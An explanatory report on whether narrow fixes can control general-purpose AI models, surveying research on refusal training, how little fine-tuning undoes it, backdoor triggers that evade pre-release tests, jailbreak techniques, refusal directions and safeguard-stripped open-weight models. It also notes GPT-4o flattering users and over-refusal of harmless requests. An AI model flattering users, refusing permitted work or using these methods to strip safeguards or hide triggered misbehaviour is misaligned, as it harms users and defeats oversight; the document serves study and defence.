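# Whether targeted fixes can control broadly capable general-purpose AI models

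## What a targeted fix is and how to judge one

A targeted fix is a narrow change to an AI model, its training, or the software around it, meant to alter one behaviour or ability and leave everything else unchanged. Developers use targeted fixes when a model is broadly useful but does something they don't want, such as explaining how to build a bomb, because training a new model would be very expensive. They might teach the model to decline the request, remove the knowledge it needs to answer, or filter requests before they reach the model. Researchers disagree about whether such fixes can control models that can attempt almost any task involving language or a computer.

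### How a general-purpose model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. Most of the leading ones are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units, called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 1, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and this result is its activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every word the model processes.

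Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text from across the internet. They then pretrain the model on this text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each mistake. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers shape it further through fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller set of examples, such as radiology images for a hospital, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't.

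Models usually learn to refuse at this later stage. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests too. The model still has whatever chemistry knowledge it picked up in pretraining. It also uses the same set of weights to translate a poem, debug a program and answer the chemistry question. Ordinary training sets aside no part of the network for chemistry that an engineer could later remove.

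Fine-tuning does not have to change all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a grid W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have only 65,536. This saving also helps attackers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

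They could do it that cheaply because Meta had published the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot take them back afterward.

### Where a fix can go

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that limiting what a model can do should be treated separately from trying to give it good values. They sort the available controls into three layers: the training data, the model itself, and the system around it. It helps to split the model layer into changes to weights and changes to activations, because the two have different consequences.

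| Place | Example of a fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove papers on making viruses more lethal before pretraining | If the filter misses some, the developer must train again |
| Weights | Refusal training; pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero; unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge | Further training can reverse the change |
| Activations | Steering, which adds or removes a pattern of activation while the model runs | The weights, and the knowledge in them, stay as they were |
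| Inputs and outputs | A second model that blocks bomb-making questions, or the answers to them | Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch it off |

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training, steering and filters suppress capabilities. Data filtering and unlearning are meant to remove them, although unlearned knowledge has been known to come back. Suppression and removal look the same in everyday use because the dangerous answer doesn't appear in either case. The difference shows when someone works hard to get the answer, and no test can yet certify that a capability is gone rather than hidden.

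### Why narrow fixes attract people

Targeted fixes are attractive partly because they cost little. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while a steering fix needs little more than a set of examples and modest computation. A narrow fix may also preserve the model's useful abilities. A model that lost its general knowledge of biology along with its knowledge of bioweapons would be of little use to a hospital.

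The more interesting reason is that some behaviours do seem to be located in small parts of a network. A layer with 4,096 neurons produces 4,096 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a meaningful property corresponds to a direction in such a space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a famous example from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives the list for "queen", or one close to it.

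*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two small open-weight models, a single direction was enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, but five directions were not enough to control refusal in more general contexts. This is an early hint that "refusal" may be one word for several things.

Changing a small number of weights also looks promising. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, and the model kept most of its other abilities. The same method could not cleanly remove factual knowledge, so a model's tendency to give harmful answers may be easier to isolate than the facts in those answers.

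### Why others doubt them

Most neurons respond to more than one kind of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, bits of code and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping directions.

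Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap seldom causes a mix-up because rare features seldom appear together.

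Colours can illustrate the problem this creates for a fix. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents three colours in two dimensions by giving red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Dark red then lands on the same point as a shade of salmon that contains all three. We can extend this example by deleting red, which means setting the first coordinate to zero. Pure green keeps about 87% of its strength. But cyan, an equal mix of green and blue, sits at (−1, 0), so the deletion moves it to (0, 0) and erases it, even though the fix was aimed only at red.

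Real networks have far more dimensions. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same line, n features in d dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For the three colours, that minimum is 1/2. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions with very many features, it is about 1/64, so the harm to any one neighbour can be slight, though there are many more neighbours to harm. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. If so, refusal could be a better target for a fix than an obscure fact about a pathogen.

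Skills can be entangled in a network, as features can. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on puzzles about strings of ones and zeros. They then pruned as many neurons as they could while preserving the ability to solve one puzzle, hoping to remove the ability to solve a second. A little more training often restored part of the second skill, though in some networks pruning alone removed it permanently. In one network where it did not, retraining with a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons separated the two skills.

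The same experiments suggest a reason why developers don't simply build narrow models to begin with. None of the 40 networks trained only on a hard puzzle learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included the simpler puzzles that made it up. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived, and plenty of narrow systems work well without broad training, but networks may need broad training to learn some skills at all.

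Two further doubts concern knowledge, and they would remain even if a model's internals were neatly organized. First, a model that has lost a dangerous recipe may work it out again from harmless facts it still has. Second, much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. The virology behind a vaccine also helps someone trying to make a pathogen, and whether an answer does harm can depend on who is asking. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal may be out of reach, but they argue that most would-be attackers have limited money and skill, so a fix that only makes misuse harder still stops many of them. That seems right, but it means one should measure how hard a fix is to defeat and how much it hinders everyone else in the meantime.

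### Four tests of a fix

In their paper on steering, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) call the first two tests efficacy, whether an intervention changes what it targets, and specificity, whether it changes only that. Their running example is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A fix that makes the model more helpful here has efficacy, but judging whether it is a good fix also requires checking what else it changed.

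Goyal and Daumé check general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, closely related behaviours such as refusing real requests for weapons, and whether those related behaviours hold when someone attacks the model. For each, they subtract the original model's score from the altered model's score. Most earlier studies of steering measured only general abilities, if they measured side effects at all.

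A fix for a general-purpose model has to pass four tests. It must change the target behaviour (effect) and nothing else (specificity). It must work in every language, topic and phrasing where the risk appears (coverage). It must also keep working after later changes to the model and under deliberate attack (durability).

Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 harmful requests in a test (80%). After its developer applies a fix, it answers only 50 (5%), so the effect is large.

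Refusals of harmless requests meanwhile rise from 2% to 12%. How much this matters depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If it is one in a hundred, then over 10,000 requests the fix prevents 75 harmful answers and refuses 990 more harmless requests, about 13 for each harmful answer prevented. If it is one in ten, the ratio is close to one to one. The fix might be acceptable for a specialist tool that receives many harmful requests, but probably not for a homework helper.

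Readers can't judge coverage from the percentages without knowing what was in the test. If every question was in English and about explosives, the 5% applies only to English questions about explosives. The same chatbot might still answer four in five questions about nerve agents, or four in five Swahili questions about explosives.

The invented fix does worst on durability, because it fails after further training on 50 examples. A developer who measured only its effect would have called it a success.

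### Three threats to durability

How much those 50 examples matter depends on who can train the model, and why they are doing it.

A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own customer-service transcripts can weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident, separate from misuse, and point to evidence that ordinary, widely used training sets can cause it. A developer's safety results therefore describe the model as released, and the company would have to run the tests again on its own version.

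Attackers can misuse a model through prompts alone, without training it. A jailbreak is a prompt or other input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attackers writing requests in Morse code, using languages that are scarce in the training data, and splitting a request for help hot-wiring a car into two innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most well-known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least watch for attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

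An attacker who holds the weights has far more freedom. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe it, such a person can switch off any external filter, then fine-tune, prune or steer the model in private for as long as it takes. Inventors of defences often report that these withstand thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best give way after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even a model that held out for thousands of steps might cost an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. (Some companies sell fine-tuning on closed models, so a customer can try something similar without the weights, though the company can inspect the training data.)

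The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the earlier one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defender can at most make the job sufficiently tedious.

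## Refusal training and how little fine-tuning undoes it

Developers rely heavily on refusal training to keep chatbots from giving dangerous help. The training changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one.

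For each example refusal, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the refusal more likely after the harmful request. It does this by reducing the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the refusal. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 at 90%, so the algorithm makes the biggest adjustments for tokens that the model gives a low probability. Many developers also have the model write its own answers and use reinforcement learning to reward refusals among them.

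Further training on other examples uses the same kind of algorithm to change the same weights, so it can move the probabilities back. Over the past few years, this has turned out to take surprisingly little training.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its closed models, by uploading examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this model and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They wrote 330 such requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The percentages below are the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures vary because the models' standing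 instructions varied.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples designed to weaken refusals, with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

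The first attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to answer harmful requests in general rather than just memorising the ten bad answers in that data.

The last two rows matter more to honest customers. Nobody had chosen Alpaca or Dolly to do damage, yet a single training pass through either one weakened both models' refusals. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that tested only for hate speech, for example, could have missed the problem. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals further.

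These models are now very old, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. The figures are best read as showing how weak the protection was in 2023. Whether other models share the weakness depends on its cause.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that a little fine-tuning can undo refusal training because the training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was.

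Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without refusal training has an 80% chance of opening a harmful answer and, once it has, a 90% chance of finishing it. The chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Refusal training could cut the first chance to 0.1% and leave the second unchanged. The chance of a complete harmful answer would then drop to 0.09%, and the model would look very safe in a test. But if anything got the model past its opening words, it would still finish the harmful answer 90% of the time.

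Several findings suggest that real models are like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the answers of the base version, which had no refusal training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, a Google model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from their pretraining text how a sentence with that opening usually continues.

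The researchers also compared the trained models' probabilities for each token of harmful answers with those of their base versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

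The training methods help explain the pattern. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so the examples don't show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

If refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, fine-tuning needs to change only a few probabilities to undo them. The trained model assigns very low probability to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so the loss produces the largest adjustments there. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens' probabilities changed the most, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

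To fix this, they trained the model on 256 answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new version produced harmful content 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. An automated search for strings of text that trigger compliance succeeded on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%. The model became only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older model, its answers won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

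The remedy helped less against fine-tuning. The new version lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it. Later methods have extended refusals deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations indicate harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, so the model can apparently represent the harm and still continue writing. This signal appears mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn.

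### Why harmless training ought to be harmless

It is less obvious why fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics should affect a model's refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an argument that it shouldn't.

A model with n weights can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, which fine-tuning moves. The harm a small move Δθ does to a behaviour such as refusal can be measured as the average drop in the log probability of the responses the developer wanted. This is roughly ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in the space, and the eigenvalue of each measures how much harm a move in that direction does. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, refusals depend on a small "sensitive subspace", and the model can move much further in the remaining directions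 without much harm, at least while the approximation holds.

Now suppose fine-tuning on an unrelated task moves a model with n weights in a random direction. If the sensitive subspace has d dimensions, on average a share d/n of the move's squared length lies within it. With 1,000 sensitive dimensions and a billion weights, that share is one part in a million, so the training would almost always move the model very little within the subspace.

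Real fine-tuning follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, rather than a random direction, and the gradient changes as the model moves. A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how this can harm refusals. Both weights start at zero, refusals depend only on y, the harm is y²/2, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. The slope of this loss in the y direction is −x, which is zero at the start, so training at first changes only x and refusals seem safe. But as x grows, the slope in y is no longer zero, and training increases y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the harm is about t⁴/8. At t = 0.2 it is 0.0002, and at t = 0.4 it is 0.0033, roughly 16 times as much.

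Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this that holds only when a model and a task meet three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the sensitivity lies in d directions, and each of these matters by at least some amount λ.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient has almost no component in those directions, at most a small number ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the gradient turns towards those directions at a rate of at least γ.

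If g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, then after a time t the model has moved by about −tg + (t²/2)Hg. The second condition makes the −tg term nearly vanish inside the sensitive subspace. The third condition makes the size of the (t²/2)Hg term at least γt²/2 there, once each direction is weighted by how much it matters. Harm is half the square of this weighted distance, so its leading part is at least γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies that lower bound by 16. Someone who checked the model early could therefore see almost no change and then, not much later, find that its refusals had collapsed.

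The main version of the proof also assumes that the original model is already perfect at the behaviour in question, though an appendix gives a weaker condition that is sufficient. The proof treats training as a continuous process instead of a series of separate steps. It applies only to a stretch of training long enough for the t² term to overtake any contribution from the gradient at the start, and short enough for the approximations to hold.

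The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. (At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001.) The fourth-power bound follows only if that error is small.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition. If γ is zero for some task, the theorem predicts no harm from fine-tuning on it. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, because the calculation requires too much compute for models of this size, and they did not track harm over time to see whether it grew as t⁴.

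The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. They found that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions, as the first condition requires. When all the weights were trained on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.98 it reached after training on openly harmful data, while Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When Llama was trained on the same problems with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on, it scored 1.10. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that some loss of safety is unavoidable.

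The researchers also computed how far each dataset had moved a model within the sensitive subspace. When all the weights could change, most of the damaging datasets moved it further than the harmless ones did, though one damaging dataset was hard to distinguish from them. With LoRA, the movement showed no clear relation to the harm. The experiments support the idea of a small sensitive subspace. The bending that gives the theory its fourth power is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it in a real model. If it is real, a defence that shields the sensitive directions only at the start of training would fail later.

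### Is the knowledge of what to refuse still there?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in newer models, which suggests that the 2023 results were not just a fault of early ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training until the models answered none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned every weight on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, after which the models answered between 59.6% and 85.7% of the harmful requests.

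More refusal training did not reliably help. Llama with 256 extra safety examples ended at 85.7%, worse than the 75.4% for the version with none. With about 10,000 extra examples, it ended at 59.6%. Both Qwen versions with extra training ended slightly worse than the version without.

Guo and colleagues tested whether such failures come from a few training examples whose gradients conflict with safety, as some researchers argue. They fine-tuned models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. In most cases the models answered fewer harmful requests, but they still answered more than half.

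The researchers' own explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. Refusal training had made the model's refusals much less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and fine-tuning brought this sensitivity back, mainly near the output. In one part of the final layer it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary science task. This complicates Springer and colleagues' theory, in which the steep directions already exist when fine-tuning starts. When the researchers decoded the activations at each layer, they found that the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew more.

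They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its lean towards refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token. Copying it would bring back the safe model's choice almost regardless of where the damage was.

The repairs are more convincing evidence that the models could still recognise harmful requests, since a model that had lost this ability could hardly relearn it from ten examples. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut Llama's rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version, without any further training. The study covered only English and models of seven or eight billion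 parameters, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would weaken refusals in larger models.

### How much of the damage is real?

Fine-tuning in these experiments also reduced the models' general ability. For the Llama model that reached 85.7%, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. A company that noticed such a drop would probably discard the model and train again more gently.

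Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the whole field in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Researchers often choose the length and settings of their fine-tuning arbitrarily, when a real user would choose whatever made the model best at the intended task. The team therefore used LoRA to fine-tune four models on tasks with checkable answers, and measured both accuracy and safety after each of five passes through the data. To test safety, they asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions.

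Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes of training and then recovered. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started. Qwen-3-4B often became safer. After training on mathematics problems, its most accurate version gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the questions, down from 27.0%. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

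Some of the apparent damage was a scoring error. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often replied to unsafe questions with a single letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the answers with Llama Guard, which marked many of these replies as unsafe even though a single letter contains no harmful information. The measured rate of harm rose to 48.7%. Results also depended on the choice of test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of questions and more dangerous on another.

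The earlier results still stand, but these mean that "fine-tuning breaks safety" is too simple a claim about honest users. The damage can be severe or absent, depending on the model, the method and the length of training. LoRA does less damage than changing every weight. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples rose only to 11.0% after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 59.6% after full fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, it reached 31.2% after LoRA training. A company that tests its own version also needs a judge that can tell a harmful answer from a broken one.

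None of this is much comfort against someone who wants the refusals gone. Such a person would simply pick the settings that work.

### What a provider can do about it

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can respond in several ways, such as inspecting the training data. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests in the training examples and 21 of the 100 answers, while GPT-4 flagged every example. But none of the tools Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples with no openly harmful content, and a filter for harmful text would not be expected to reject a benign dataset such as Alpaca.

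The provider can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

A third option follows from the finding about the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues (2024) changed the fine-tuning loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not move far from those of the original model. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The change only slightly reduced the benefit of fine-tuning for summarising conversations, where the model scored 50.1 instead of 51.7. The reduction was larger in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead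 of 41.7%.

Finally, the provider can test the fine-tuned model and refuse to release it if it fails. This would catch most cases where a customer weakens the model's refusals by accident. A determined customer could still get around the test by training the model to misbehave mainly when a request includes a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% of those that included the phrase.

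Together these measures make a reasonable defence for a closed model. All of them depend on the provider running the training.

### When anyone can do the training

An open-weight model has no such gatekeeper, and defences built into the weights only slow an attacker down. A careful developer therefore has to assume that someone will remove the refusals.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what attackers could do by retraining the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed a skilled group with perhaps several million dollars of computing that could retrain a model of this kind but not build one. Using its own training methods, OpenAI reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's score on a hard science test. It then trained the model to be as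 capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat human experts on those questions but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The team compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk, meaning that o3 would not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and in hacking. It was only slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, and those models would probably have done better if the team had given them the same dangerous training.

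These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The argument for release hardly relied on refusal training, since the company assumed the refusals were already gone and asked how much harm the model could do without them. This seems to me the right question for an open-weight release, but the approach is reassuring only while the model could do little harm. Comparing each model with those already available also has a weakness, because risk could build up over a long series of releases, each of which adds only a little and passes the comparison.

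 The right question is harder to answer well now than it was in 2025, because open-weight models have become much more capable.

The supply of models without refusals has grown too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. People who download these models don't need to spend $0.20 or know how to fine-tune. The count doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for.

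Hugging Face's rules forbid models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In October it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. But *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reported that other unrestricted models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its safeguards were removed, complied with every harmful request in the tests.

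People who work with these models disagree about whether they should be available. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who built a tool for removing safeguards, told reporters that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving the models away but accepts that they help security professionals investigate weaknesses, which an ordinary model may refuse to do. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants ways to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards at once.

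## Locating refusal in the network and trying to protect it

If refusals depended on a small part of the network, a developer could lock that part and let customers train the rest. Since 2024 several teams have reported finding such a part, though they disagree about what it consists of. Locking it may not protect the refusals, because training could undo them by changing other parts of the network. Researchers who edit facts in language models had already run into a similar problem.

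### Finding a fact and changing it

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to a list of activations for each token, which the next layer takes as input.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which parts recall a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown":

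1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually names the wrong city.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 90% in the clean run, 1% in the corrupted run and 46% in the restored run. Restoring those activations raised the probability by 45 percentage points, so they must carry a lot of information about the fact.

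Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

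They then used this to change facts with an editing method called ROME, which treats a grid of MLP weights W as a lookup table. The subject supplies a key k, and Wk is the value the model retrieves. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value v that produces the answer "Paris", then changes W so that k retrieves v and the values for other keys change as little as possible. The new grid is W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and Λ is proportional to the error v − Wk. On a standard test, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time.

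In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the success of editing was connected to tracing. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%.

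One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The experiments covered only short English statements in two fairly small models.

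The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact in the unedited model, but the best place to change the fact may be elsewhere.

### Four accounts of where refusal sits

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of refusal, which is based on activations. The researchers studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless group from those for the harmful group to get a direction. They computed a direction for every layer and for several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour.

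Removing a direction from a list of activations x means subtracting the part of x that lies along that direction. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, the new list is x − r(r·x). For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then r·x is 2, and x becomes (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r.

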